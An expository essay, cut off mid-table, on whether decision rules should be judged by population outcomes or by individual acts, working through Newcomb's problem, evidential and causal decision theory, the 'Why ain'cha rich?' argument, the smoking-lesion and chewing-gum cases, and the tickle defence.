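# Whether to Evaluate Decision Rules by Population Outcomes or by Individual Acts

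## What is being judged, a rule across a population or a single act?

Decision theory studies how a person should choose when the results of her acts are uncertain. Much of it compares decision rules, which are general methods for choosing an act in each decision problem. We can judge a rule by how well the people who follow it fare, or by whether the act it picks in a single choice is the best one open to the chooser, holding her circumstances fixed. These two standards usually agree. People who look before crossing the road have fewer accidents, and looking is also the best act for each of them. But the standards disagree in some problems, the best known of which is Newcomb's problem.

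### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis of it in 1969. A person faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and she keeps whatever is inside. Earlier, a predictor with a long record of success predicted her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. She knows all of this except what he predicted.

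In Nozick's version both boxes were opaque, but Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, point out that a transparent first box makes the story easier to tell without changing its structure. Other details matter more, and the statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, lists the conditions the puzzle depends on. The chooser has ample time to think, but only after the predictor has filled the boxes, so deliberating then cannot affect their contents. She cares only about money, and each extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last. There are no later rounds, so she has no reason to take one box now to build a reputation.

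One-boxers argue from the likely result of each choice. The predictor is nearly always right, so nearly everyone who takes only the opaque box finds $1 million in it, while nearly everyone who takes both boxes finds the opaque one empty and leaves with $1,000. A person who wants money should therefore take only the opaque box.

The argument for two-boxing starts from the fact that the predictor has already either put the million in the opaque box or left it empty, and nothing the chooser does now will change that. If the million is there, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking only the opaque box yields $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both yields $1,000 and taking only the opaque box yields nothing. Two-boxing yields $1,000 more in either case. Decision theorists say that one act dominates another when it does better in every possible state of the world, and it seems hard to deny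 that a person should prefer a dominant act.

In 1974, Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* printed Nozick's response to the many letters readers had sent about the problem. Many of the one-boxers thought the dominance argument was an attempt to outwit the predictor, which would fail because he would have foreseen it. Nozick replied that the two-boxer does not hope to outwit him. She fully expects the opaque box to be empty and to leave with $1,000, but she takes both boxes because taking only an empty box would leave her with nothing.

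One correspondent, a physicist, doubted that the contents are settled before someone looks, and compared the box to an electron that takes no definite path through two slits. Nozick replied by imagining that the far side of the opaque box is transparent and that a witness has been staring through it for a week. This does not seem to change the decision problem significantly, but it makes the idea that the contents are unsettled much less appealing.

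### When dominance reasoning fails

Dominance arguments sometimes go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. But studying makes passing more likely, so he can't treat the result as fixed in advance.

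Many of Gardner's correspondents found the same flaw in the argument for two-boxing. The million is far more likely to be in the opaque box if the chooser takes only that box, so the box's contents are not probabilistically independent of her choice. They also pointed out that one can list the possible states instead as "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". The probabilities of these states are the same whichever act she chooses, but now neither act dominates. If the predictor is right, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000; if he is wrong, one-boxing pays nothing and two-boxing pays $1,001,000.

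Nozick had formulated a principle of this kind himself, which allows dominance reasoning only where the states are probabilistically independent of the acts and otherwise weighs each outcome by its probability given the act. He rejected it because of the following case. A man knows that either S or T is his father. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and T did not carry the gene. According to a well-confirmed theory, anyone who inherits the gene also inherits a tendency toward scholarly behaviour. The man is deciding between graduate school and professional baseball, and mildly prefers the academic life. Suppose he chooses baseball to avoid the disease, reasoning that choosing graduate school would be a sign that S is his father and that he will die young, while choosing baseball would be a sign that T is his father. His choice cannot affect which man is his father or whether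 he inherited the gene.

Nozick calls this "perfectly wild", and it is hard to disagree. The man's choice is good evidence about who his father is, but it has no influence on that. So a lack of probabilistic independence can't be enough to defeat a dominance argument, and Nozick concluded that the test is whether the act influences the state.

The gene in this story is a common cause. It influences both the act and the outcome, so the two are correlated even though neither causes the other. The better-known story in which a hidden gene causes both smoking and cancer works the same way. Correlation without causation is also common outside genetics. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will too. The first toss doesn't affect the second, but the coin's bias influences both.

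Newcomb's problem, as usually read, also has a common cause. In one version of Nozick's story, the predictor measures people's brain states before he makes his forecasts. The same brain state then leads the chooser to her choice and the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Such a cause can be called an agent type, which is a lasting feature of a person, such as a gene, a brain state or a disposition, that exists before the choice and on which a reward may depend.

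Nozick did not think that the baseball case settles Newcomb's problem by itself. Whatever makes one case clear and the other difficult might also be a reason to decide them differently, so anyone who argues from the parallel must explain why the difficult case seems less clear. He asked the same of one-boxers who said the problem was equivalent to one in which the chooser moves first and the predictor watches.

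### Evidential and causal decision theory

Two decision rules grew out of this dispute. Evidential decision theory (EDT) says to choose the act with the best expected outcome, given the evidence that the act itself provides. Causal decision theory (CDT) is a family of rules that say to choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. Let u(A, K) be the value of doing act A when the world is in state K. Then the two rules rank acts by these sums, taken over all the states K:

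EDT: V(A) = Σ Pr(K given A) × u(A, K)

CDT: U(A) = Σ Pr(K) × u(A, K)

EDT and CDT differ only in how they weight the states. EDT uses the probability the chooser would give each state if she learned she was doing A, while CDT uses the probability she gives it now, which is the same for every act. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who brought the contrast into print in 1978, described V as measuring how welcome the news of the act would be and U as measuring how effective the act is at getting what one wants.

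The CDT formula only makes sense if the act cannot affect the states K. David Lewis, in his 1981 version, called these states dependency hypotheses. Each is a full statement of how the things the chooser cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. Two matter in Newcomb's problem. In the first, taking one box would yield $1,000,000 and taking both would yield $1,001,000. In the second, taking one would yield nothing and taking both would yield $1,000. Some other formulations of CDT use the probabilities of statements such as "if I were to take one box, the box would turn out to be full". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the different formulations make equivalent recommendations wherever their background assumptions hold, and all of them lead to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

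Now suppose that the predictor is 90% reliable. Schmidtz and Wright work through the EDT sums. For a one-boxer the probability of a full box is 0.9, and for a two-boxer it is 0.1:

V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

EDT therefore favours one-boxing by $799,000. For CDT, let p be the probability that the chooser gives to the box being full, whatever that is:

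U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing yields exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of p, so the advice is the same whether the chooser is almost sure that the box is full or almost sure that it is empty.

Lewis restricted the states in the CDT formula to ones the chooser's act cannot affect. "The predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong" don't qualify, because once the boxes are full or empty, her own act makes the prediction right or wrong. If the million is there, she makes the predictor right by taking one box and wrong by taking both. Without the restriction, someone could put these states into the formula with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, get $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing again, and wrongly conclude that CDT favours one-boxing.

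The two rules can conflict even when the predictor is far less than 90% reliable. With these prizes, EDT favours one-boxing once his accuracy exceeds 50.05%, a threshold that many of Gardner's correspondents worked out for themselves. This bears on the complaint that the problem is too fantastic to teach much about rational choice. The philosopher Arif Ahmed has called it science fiction that no real person will ever face. Neal replies that a predictor could beat the threshold with present-day means by exploiting statistical patterns in how people choose. Problems with this structure might also arise in less artificial settings. Spencer, in *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a volume that Ahmed edited, mentions monetary policy, elections and prisoner's dilemmas.

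However, "90% reliable" is ambiguous, as the philosopher Isaac Levi pointed out in 1975. The EDT calculations need the predictor to be right for 90% of one-boxers and for 90% of two-boxers, which an overall success rate of 90% does not guarantee. Suppose nine people out of ten take both boxes, and the predictor always forecasts "both". He is right 90% of the time, but every opaque box is empty, so a person's choice gives no evidence about what is in hers. Neal removes the ambiguity by requiring the same accuracy for both groups, and the calculations above assume this too.

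### How opinion divides

Of the first 148 letters to *Scientific American* from readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Most of the rest said the conditions were impossible or inconsistent, and five recommended some form of cheating.

Professional philosophers lean slightly the other way. In the latest PhilPapers survey, from 2020, 39% of the 1,071 philosophers who answered the question accepted or leaned toward two boxes, 31% accepted or leaned toward one box, and 31% gave some other answer, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. Another 714 respondents skipped the question or did not feel familiar enough with it. Two-boxing has a much larger lead among decision theorists. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports 73% for two-boxing and 21% for one-boxing in this group, although it included only 48 people.

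### Two standards, and two ways to compare populations

After fifty-seven years, both sides accept the sums above but still dispute which one should be used to evaluate the choice. A population of choosers makes the dispute easier to see. Suppose that 1,000 people take one box and 1,000 take both, and that the predictor correctly predicts 90% of each group.

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
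| Opaque box full | 900 people, $1,000,000 each | 100 people, $1,001,000 each |
| Opaque box empty | 100 people, $0 each | 900 people, $1,000 each |
| Average | $900,000 | $101,000 |

One-boxers are richer by $799,000 on average, but within either of the first two rows, two-boxers are richer by $1,000. The averages differ so much because the predictor put most one-boxers in the top row and most two-boxers in the second before anyone chose. Judging by population outcomes means comparing the averages in the bottom row. Someone who judges individual acts says that each person is already in one of the two rows above it, whether or not she knows which, and that her choice can only change which column she is in.

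The averages are the same as EDT's figures because, if the chooser regards herself as a random member of this crowd, the probability of a full box given her act is the frequency of full boxes among people who acted that way.

William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to Gardner, noticed this very early. He objected that the one-boxer compares the average payoff of people who chose one box with that of people who chose two, instead of computing the alternative payoffs open to a given individual. Nozick thought Bamberger was one of the few two-boxers writing in who tried to diagnose the other side's mistake, but that he left the main question open, since one still has to decide which probabilities an individual should use for herself. Another reader, Stephen Weiss, tried to reconcile the two sides by proposing that one argument maximizes expectation and the other maximizes correct decision.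 Nozick replied that this doesn't explain why the correct decision would differ from the one that maximizes expectation.

Group averages can still be a sensible guide for an individual who knows little else. Schmidtz and Wright say that if all they knew for sure was that one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers roughly $100,000, they would take one box, because they could not rule out that the choice somehow influences the contents. If the opaque box then became transparent, they would take both. On this view, the averages matter as evidence about whether the choice affects the contents, and they stop mattering once the chooser is confident that it doesn't. A committed evidentialist would disagree, because she considers the averages relevant even when she is certain that there is no influence, as long as she cannot see into the box.

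The population standard has two versions, because "how well do the followers of this rule fare?" can mean two things. One is the observed comparison, between the average outcome of people who in fact act or decide in one way and that of people who act or decide in another. The table above is an observed comparison of acts. An observed comparison of rules would need more information, since people may take two boxes out of greed or on a whim, without ever having heard of CDT.

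The imposed-rule comparison takes one population and compares the average outcome it would have if everyone in it were made to follow one rule with the average it would have if everyone were made to follow another. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) formalizes this idea with a performance metric based on hypothetical interventions that enforce a given decision theory across a population, as education or policy might do. The two comparisons can give opposite results because people who act differently of their own accord may also differ in agent type, whereas imposing a rule on everyone changes what people do but may leave their types, and the rewards attached to those types, unchanged.

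## Does the wealth of one-boxers show that one-boxing is rational?

One-boxers often defend their choice by pointing out that they end up far richer than two-boxers. They ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" The argument, which philosophers call "Why ain'cha rich?", is that a rule is irrational if its followers foreseeably end up poorer than followers of a rival rule. Neal offers an opposing taunt, "You could have done better", which two-boxers can direct at every one-boxer, since each one-boxer left $1,000 behind.

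### The premises

In 2012 Ahmed and the philosopher Huw Price set the argument out in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. In Newcomb's problem, the average return to one-boxing is higher than the average return to two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is true.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So CDT commits anyone who faces the problem to the foreseeably worse option.

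They conclude that one-boxing is rational, because it is rational to play a strategy that everyone knows will do better on average.

Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that the first premise needs no experiment, since anyone who accepts the description of the problem already has all the evidence she needs for it. The second premise rules out luck. A lottery winner is richer than her neighbour who saved, but nobody could have foreseen that, so her wealth doesn't show that buying the ticket was wise. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* is a dialogue between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. Chloe protests that she was merely unlucky and might have left with $1,001,000. Erica answers that if they played many times against a 90% reliable predictor, their average winnings would almost certainly be close to $900,000 for Erica and $101,000 for Chloe. Chloe's bad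 luck was therefore predictable, given her choice.

The third step is less secure because it can be read in two ways. It may mean that people who take one box will foreseeably end up richer than people who take both, which follows from the first two premises and which two-boxers accept. Or it may mean that a given person would end up richer by taking one box than by taking both, which two-boxers deny and the premises don't establish. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, traced the disagreement to two kinds of conditional. One-boxers are moved by the thought that if they take one box, they will be millionaires. Two-boxers are moved by the thought, which can be true of the same person, that if they took only one box, they would be $1,000 poorer than if they took both.

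An evidentialist might try to complete the argument by adding that an act is rational if and only if it maximizes expected return. Wells objects that expected return here is just V, the quantity that EDT maximizes, so the argument would assume EDT in order to prove it. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. People who follow EDT in Newcomb's problem are richer, on average, than people who follow CDT. If the best explanation of this difference in wealth is that EDT gives rational advice and CDT gives irrational advice, the difference supports EDT. A causalist who accepts that the difference exists then has to explain it another way.

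### The causalist's explanation

In 1978, Gibbard and Harper offered an explanation of why one-boxers end up richer than two-boxers. They concluded that if someone is very good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards predicted irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded". On this view, the wealth gap reflects the predictor's policy.

Lewis agreed, but preferred to say that irrationality is "pre-rewarded", since "rewarded" might suggest that the irrational act brings in the money. The two-boxers did not turn down a million, because no million was available when they chose. Schwarz adds in *Why ain'cha rich?* that practical rationality means doing the best one can in the situation one is in, and the two-boxers did that.

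Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, calls this the "opportunity defence" and attacks it using an example from the debate about free will. In a Frankfurt case, someone stands ready to force a person to act in a certain way if she is about to do otherwise, but she acts that way of her own accord and he never steps in. Philosophers who use such cases typically say that she had no opportunity to do anything else. Ahmed argues that anyone who agrees cannot also use the opportunity defence. His argument challenges causalists who accept this verdict on Frankfurt cases, but others can reject it.

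James Joyce developed the causalist reply further in 1999, using a version of the problem without boxes. A psychologist offers people a $1,000 bill, having already put $1,000,000 in the bank account of anyone he expected to refuse it. Irene refuses the bill and is rich. Rachel takes it, and when Irene asks why she isn't rich, Rachel replies that she is not the type of person the psychologist expects to refuse. She knew this about herself, so she reasonably thought that $1,000 was the most she could get. When Irene asks, Rachel admits that she wishes she were the refusing type, but says she is wishing for Irene's options, not endorsing Irene's choice. A person of either type is $1,000 better off if she takes the bill.

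Joyce's version improves on Gibbard and Harper's. They say the predictor rewards irrationality, but a one-boxer will not accept that she is irrational. In Joyce's version, Rachel only needs to say that the money depends on agent type, which was fixed before anyone chose. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, favours one-boxing, but thinks Joyce's reply defeats the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument and that one-boxers need a different one.

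### Bluecomb

Wells uses a case he calls Bluecomb to show how agent type can explain a wealth gap. The two boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but a highly reliable observer replaces the predictor. He looked at the chooser yesterday and put the million in the opaque box if he judged that she had blue eyes. Two people face this problem every month. Blue, who has blue eyes, always takes one box, and Green, who has green eyes, always takes both. They forget each round before the next and always believe they are choosing only once. If the observer is right 90% of the time, Blue averages $900,000 a month and Green averages $101,000, the same figures as in Newcomb's problem.

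Blue is nevertheless choosing badly. Taking the second box would have brought Blue another $1,000 every month, while Green could not have done better. Suppose that blue-eyed people tend to take one box here and other people tend to take both. Wells imagines an "insane theory" that recommends one-boxing in Bluecomb and a "sane theory" that recommends two-boxing. The followers of the insane theory will be richer on average because more of them have blue eyes, so their wealth does not show that its advice is rational.

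Wells then gives the same explanation of the gap in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box only if a brain scan shows a certain neural property, E. One-boxers tend to have E and two-boxers tend to lack it. People with E usually get the chance to win a million and people without it usually don't, so E plays the same role as blue eyes.

The insane theory isn't EDT. Blue knows the colour of Blue's own eyes, and given that knowledge, taking one box is no further evidence about what the observer saw or what he put in the box. This is screening off: once a certain fact is taken into account, the act gives no further evidence about the outcome. With the observer at 90%, a blue-eyed chooser should give a full box a probability of 0.9 whichever act she is considering, and the EDT sums are:

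V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.9 × $1,001,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $901,000

For a green-eyed chooser, the value of taking one box is $100,000 and of taking both is $101,000. Under both EDT and CDT, then, everyone who knows her own eye colour should take both boxes. Bluecomb is therefore not a counterexample to EDT, but it shows that a rule's followers can be predictably richer without choosing better.

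### How far the analogy holds

Newcomb's problem may not be enough like Bluecomb for the same verdict to apply. One difference is that Blue knows about the blue eyes, whereas someone facing the brain-scanning predictor doesn't normally know whether she has E, so her act is still evidence about the box. If she learned the result of the scan, and the contents of the box depended on nothing else, E would screen off her act, and under EDT she should take both boxes. An evidentialist can therefore accept Wells's verdict on Bluecomb and still one-box in Newcomb's problem.

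Another difference is that eye colour has nothing to do with how a person reasons. If Green had followed the insane theory, Green's eyes would still have been green, and Green would have been $1,000 a month poorer. But the predictor is trying to track the choice itself. Yudkowsky emphasises this difference in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. He would not blame anyone for missing out on a reward for having a certain gene, or for reasoning in a certain peculiar way. But Newcomb's predictor rewards everyone he expects to take one box, however they arrive at that choice. Yudkowsky quotes Rachel's speech and answers that she envies only Irene's choice, which she could have made herself. He thinks a rational person should never envy someone else's choice, and should just make that choice herself.

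Yudkowsky also warns that talk of unfair advantages could excuse any failure, since one might say that people who don't jump off cliffs have an unfair advantage over people who do. But jumping causes the fall, so a causalist already has a reason not to jump and doesn't need the excuse. Rachel envies Irene's choice together with the prediction that the psychologist made on Friday, and copying the choice on Monday would not give her that prediction.

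Newcomb's problem still differs from Bluecomb, and Barnett attributes the difference to what a decision procedure can influence. A person's decision procedure helps cause a good predictor's forecast about her, but it cannot affect whether she has a lesion or what colour her eyes are. If she became a committed one-boxer before the predictor examined her, she would help cause the box to be full. Yudkowsky notes that causalists agree she should make this commitment if she can, but they disagree with him about what she should do after the prediction.

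Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, explains the disagreement by treating decision problems as imaginary experiments. An experimenter can test acts while holding fixed whatever they don't cause, including the prediction. Two-boxing then earns $1,000 more. Or she can test decision theories and let the predictor respond to each person's theory. Then people whose theory recommends one-boxing tend to get the million. In Bluecomb, the insane theory would lose $1,000 in both experiments, because giving someone a new theory doesn't change her eyes. So the wealth gap in Newcomb's problem can be evidence about which rule is more profitable to have when the predictor makes his prediction, as long as he responds to the rule. It doesn't follow that one-boxing is the better act after he has made it.

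### Who faces the same choice?

Evidentialists also reply that Wells and other causalists compare the wrong people. In Gallow's dialogue, Chloe reminds Erica of an earlier round of the game in which both boxes were transparent, a case similar to one Gibbard and Harper had used. The left box contained $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and was otherwise empty. Erica and Chloe each saw an empty left box. A third player, Fred, saw the million in his, took only that box and left behind $1,000 that he could see. Erica agrees that this was a mistake. But Fred ended up richer than she did, so Chloe asks why his wealth isn't evidence that he is rational.

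Erica answers that people make the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. Fred could see a million dollars and she could see an empty box, so their winnings don't show which of them chose better. When she and Chloe later sat in front of opaque boxes, they had the same evidence, and she thinks it is fair to compare their winnings. This condition also rules out the comparison in Bluecomb, because Blue and Green know different things about their own eyes.

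Without some such condition, the argument would also count against EDT. Greene points out that when both boxes are transparent, followers of EDT and CDT both take whatever money they can see, so they tend to end up poor. People who would leave the $1,000 even when they can see it tend to end up rich, and they could make the same argument against evidentialists.

But it isn't obvious why sameness of evidence should be the test. Schwarz would hold fixed all the relevant facts outside the chooser's control, including what is in the opaque box. On his test, someone choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 faces a different choice from someone choosing between nothing and $1,000. Among people who face the same choice, two-boxers always do better. He compares Newcomb's problem to a dinner at which guests who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu, while those who have endorsed EDT must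 choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group eats better, but that isn't evidence for CDT.

An evidentialist can agree about the dinner, because the guests can read their menus and so have different evidence. The example therefore doesn't decide between the two tests. Schwarz concedes that he has no argument for his own test that an evidentialist would have to accept. He thinks Ahmed has none for the evidential test either, and concludes that "Why ain'cha rich?" arguments always beg the question.

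### Deadlock

Lewis had called the dispute a standoff in 1981. He asked whether the two sides could at least agree that a good enough predictor can make rational people poor, whatever rationality turns out to be. He found that an evidentialist can consistently deny it. To see why, imagine that the predictor announces a new policy. He will fill the opaque box only if he expects the chooser to do whatever EDT counts as irrational, and she is almost certain that his prediction is correct. With the usual prizes, EDT favours one-boxing if the probability of a full box is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. That leaves three cases:

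- Suppose that EDT counts one-boxing as irrational. The predictor then rewards one-boxing, so a full box is almost certain given one-boxing and almost impossible given two-boxing. But in that case EDT favours one-boxing.
- Suppose that EDT counts two-boxing as irrational. The probabilities are now reversed, and EDT favours two-boxing.
- Suppose that EDT counts the two acts as equally good. Neither is irrational, so the predictor never fills the box and both probabilities are close to zero. But then EDT favours two-boxing, for the sake of the $1,000.

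Every case leads to a contradiction, so the predictor cannot carry out his policy. As soon as a chooser expects one act to go with a large enough reward, EDT recommends that act. Someone who follows CDT can expect to be poor because of what she regards as her own rationality, but a follower of EDT can never expect this at the moment of choice. In some other problems, though, a comparison of observed wealth would show that EDT's followers end up poorer on average.

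Adam Bales argued in 2018 that the deadlock arises from what a fair comparison requires. He proposed that we can judge the rationality of people's decisions by comparing their winnings only if their circumstances are the same except for the decision and what it makes a difference to. This condition is meant to be neutral, because causalists and evidentialists can both accept it while disagreeing about what "makes a difference" means. For a causalist, an act makes a difference only to what it causes. One-boxers and two-boxers usually have different amounts in their opaque boxes, and their acts did not cause that difference, so the comparison is unfair. For an evidentialist, an act makes a difference to whatever it is evidence about, including the contents of the box, so the comparison is fair.

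The argument therefore works only for someone who has already rejected the causalist's account of making a difference, which in effect means rejecting CDT. Bales thinks a common argument for CDT has the same fault. It starts from the plausible idea that a rational person considers what difference her act will make, then assumes that this means a causal difference.

Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden tried to break the deadlock in 2016 with a problem in which a perfect predictor fills three crates, A, B and C, according to which one he expects a person to take. People who take A get $1,000,000 but would have got more from B, and people who take B would have got more from C. Hare and Hedden argue that a self-aware causalist will rule out A, then B, and so take C. She will find all three crates empty. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem can at least say that her act gained her $1,000, but taking C gains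 the causalist nothing. Bales replied that the argument still compares her with people who had a million dollars in front of them, so it needs the evidentialist's idea of a fair comparison. He seems right about that, although the causalist has a weaker defence of her choice here than in Newcomb's problem.

### Two professors and their shocks

Elga's (2020) short play *Newcomb University* shows how unreliable intuitions about particular cases can be, though they may seem a better guide if neither side can win by comparing riches. A visitor meets two professors who seem equally mad. Professor Causey, a causalist, keeps sticking his finger into electrical outlets that scan the brain of anyone who approaches and predict whether she will touch them. Professor Evidentia, an evidentialist, wants to give the visitor a painful shock for her own good. Last week, a device on the ceiling predicted whether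 Evidentia would do this, and it gave the visitor twenty shocks if it predicted that Evidentia wouldn't.

| | Device predicted a touch or a shock | Device predicted neither |
|---|---|---|
| Causey touches the outlet | Ordinary shock | Pleasant melody |
| Causey leaves it alone | Stronger shock | Nothing |
| Evidentia shocks the visitor | 1 shock in total | 21 shocks in total |
| Evidentia refrains | 0 shocks in total | 20 shocks in total |

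Causey reasons that touching the outlet is better in both columns. But the predictions are extremely accurate, so he gets a shock every time, while the freshmen, most of whom keep their fingers out, get none. The visitor remarks that only the experts on avoiding shocks are getting them. This is the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument again, and it seems a powerful objection to Causey.

The same kind of comparison supports Evidentia, however. A visitor she shocks will almost certainly have had one shock in total, and a visitor she spares will almost certainly have had twenty. Yet her plan seems pointless and cruel, because firing now can't change what happened last week. The visitor remembers what happened, but when she tries to tell Evidentia, Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears, because either answer would persuade her not to fire, which would make it likely that the device had predicted this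 and given the twenty shocks.

The two situations have the same structure. Leaving the outlet alone and shocking the visitor both correspond to one-boxing, while touching the outlet and sparing the visitor both correspond to two-boxing. So anyone who condemns Causey because of his record of shocks should approve of Evidentia, and anyone who condemns Evidentia should approve of Causey. Almost no decision theorist holds a view on which both professors are irrational, though both seem irrational to the visitor.

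Elga thinks that superficial details of the stories mislead people in at least one of the cases. He doesn't conclude that EDT and CDT are both wrong, but he thinks that defenders of either rule owe an explanation of why the opposing intuition is so tempting. One possible source of error, he suggests, is that readers may not fully believe what the professors say about the equipment, and may suspect that the outlets are ordinary and the device on the ceiling is an ordinary smoke detector. If the professors themselves took those suspicions seriously enough, then under both EDT and CDT, Causey should keep his fingers out of the outlets and Evidentia should put down the stun gun.

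## Should you chew gum or smoke if a hidden gene explains the danger?

Opinion on Newcomb's problem is so divided that causalists often argue from medical cases instead. The best known is the smoking lesion, which *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) credits to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In the paper's version, a lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and also causes fatal lung cancer in 99% of those who have it. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. The question is whether a woman who can't tell if she has the lesion should smoke, given that she values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

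In this story, smoking is harmless by stipulation, but in the real world it causes lung cancer. CDT recommends smoking, because it can't give her the lesion and she would enjoy it. EDT seems to recommend abstaining, because smoking would be a sign that she has the lesion. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on a chapter of Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Schwarz says that almost everyone thinks abstaining is the wrong advice.

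Tobacco companies once promoted a similar story as fact. As Schwarz recounts in his lecture notes, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, it became widely known in the 1950s that smokers had much higher cancer rates, and the companies suggested that a genetic disposition caused both the desire to smoke and the cancer. They assumed that people who believed this would keep smoking. Schwarz uses a toy model to show that EDT seems to tell believers to stop. Smoking is worth 1 unit to the chooser and cancer costs her 10. She thinks that her probability of cancer is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she doesn't, purely because of the gene:

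V(smoke) = 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

V(abstain) = 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

These sums would be the same if smoking caused the whole difference in risk. Under CDT, smoking is better by 1 unit no matter how likely she thinks she is to get cancer.

### Chewing gum and throat abscesses

People who know that smoking kills find it hard to reason about a hypothetical case in which it is harmless. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, cites psychological research showing that people often accept the common-sense conclusion of an argument instead of the one that follows from its premises. He therefore uses an invented case about chewing gum, where readers have no prior beliefs that would interfere with their reasoning.

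In his story, a study finds that people who chew gum are far more likely to die of throat abscesses before the age of 50. Given only this study, CDT would probably recommend giving up gum too, since the obvious explanation is that gum is harmful. Then a second study finds that most chewers carry a gene called CGTA. Among carriers, 89% of chewers die of abscesses, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Among people without the gene, 8% of chewers die, compared with 11% of non-chewers. A test-tube experiment also shows that saliva from chewing gum can kill the bacteria responsible. So gum protects both groups, and the researchers suggest that natural selection gave carriers a tendency to chew because they are so vulnerable.

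The overall death rates in Yudkowsky's first study, 90% for chewers and 10% for everyone else, are inconsistent with his second study. An overall rate must lie between the rates of the groups it combines, but 90% is higher than both rates for chewers in the second study (89% and 8%), and 10% is lower than both rates for non-chewers (99% and 11%). The error doesn't affect his argument, because it is easy to find overall rates that fit. Suppose that half of a population of 2,000 carry the gene, and that 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers chew gum.

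| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 801 of 900 die (89%) | 99 of 100 die (99%) |
| Non-carriers | 8 of 100 die (8%) | 99 of 900 die (11%) |
| Everyone | 809 of 1,000 die (80.9%) | 198 of 1,000 die (19.8%) |

Chewers die about four times as often as abstainers, although chewing lowers the risk for carriers and non-carriers alike. This is because nine in ten chewers carry the gene, compared with one in ten abstainers, and the gene affects the risk far more than the gum does. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined.

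Now consider someone who has read both studies, doesn't know whether she carries the gene, and cares only about surviving. A naive follower of EDT treats herself as a random member of this population. If she chews, her probability of carrying the gene is 0.9, and if she abstains it is 0.1:

Pr(death given chewing) = 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.809

Pr(death given abstaining) = 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.11 = 0.198

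EDT, applied in this way, tells her to abstain. CDT uses the same probability of carrying the gene for both acts. If she takes that to be 0.5, the proportion in the whole population, the risks are:

Chewing: 0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.485

Abstaining: 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.55

Under CDT, she should therefore chew. These death rates are also the ones the population would have if a law made everyone chew or made everyone abstain. The advice holds for any probability g that she carries the gene, not just 0.5, because chewing lowers her risk by 0.03 + 0.07g, which is between 3 and 10 percentage points.

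Under naive EDT, she abstains if she hasn't taken a genetic test, which is strange because she knows she would chew after either result. If the test showed that she has the gene, she would compare 89% with 99% and chew. If it showed that she doesn't, she would compare 8% with 11% and again chew.

### The tickle defence

Evidentialists reply that the naive calculation ignores something the chooser knows. The gene presumably makes people chew gum by making them want it, and a person can usually tell whether she wants gum. The presence or absence of a craving therefore already gives her evidence about whether she has the gene. Chewing adds nothing to that evidence, so what she knows about her desire screens off the act.

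This is the tickle defence, which the philosophers Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey developed in the early 1980s. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, traces the name to a thought experiment about Newcomb's problem, in which the chooser feels a tickle in her little finger if and only if the million is in the opaque box. Since she can feel the tickle, she learns nothing more about the box from her choice.

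To apply the defence to the gum figures, suppose that the people in the table who chewed were exactly those who felt a craving, and that the gene affects chewing only through the craving. Someone who notices a craving then has a 0.9 probability of carrying the gene, whether or not she chews, and someone who notices no craving has a 0.1 probability.

| | Risk of death if she chews | Risk of death if she abstains |
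|---|---|---|
| She notices a craving | 80.9% | 90.2% |
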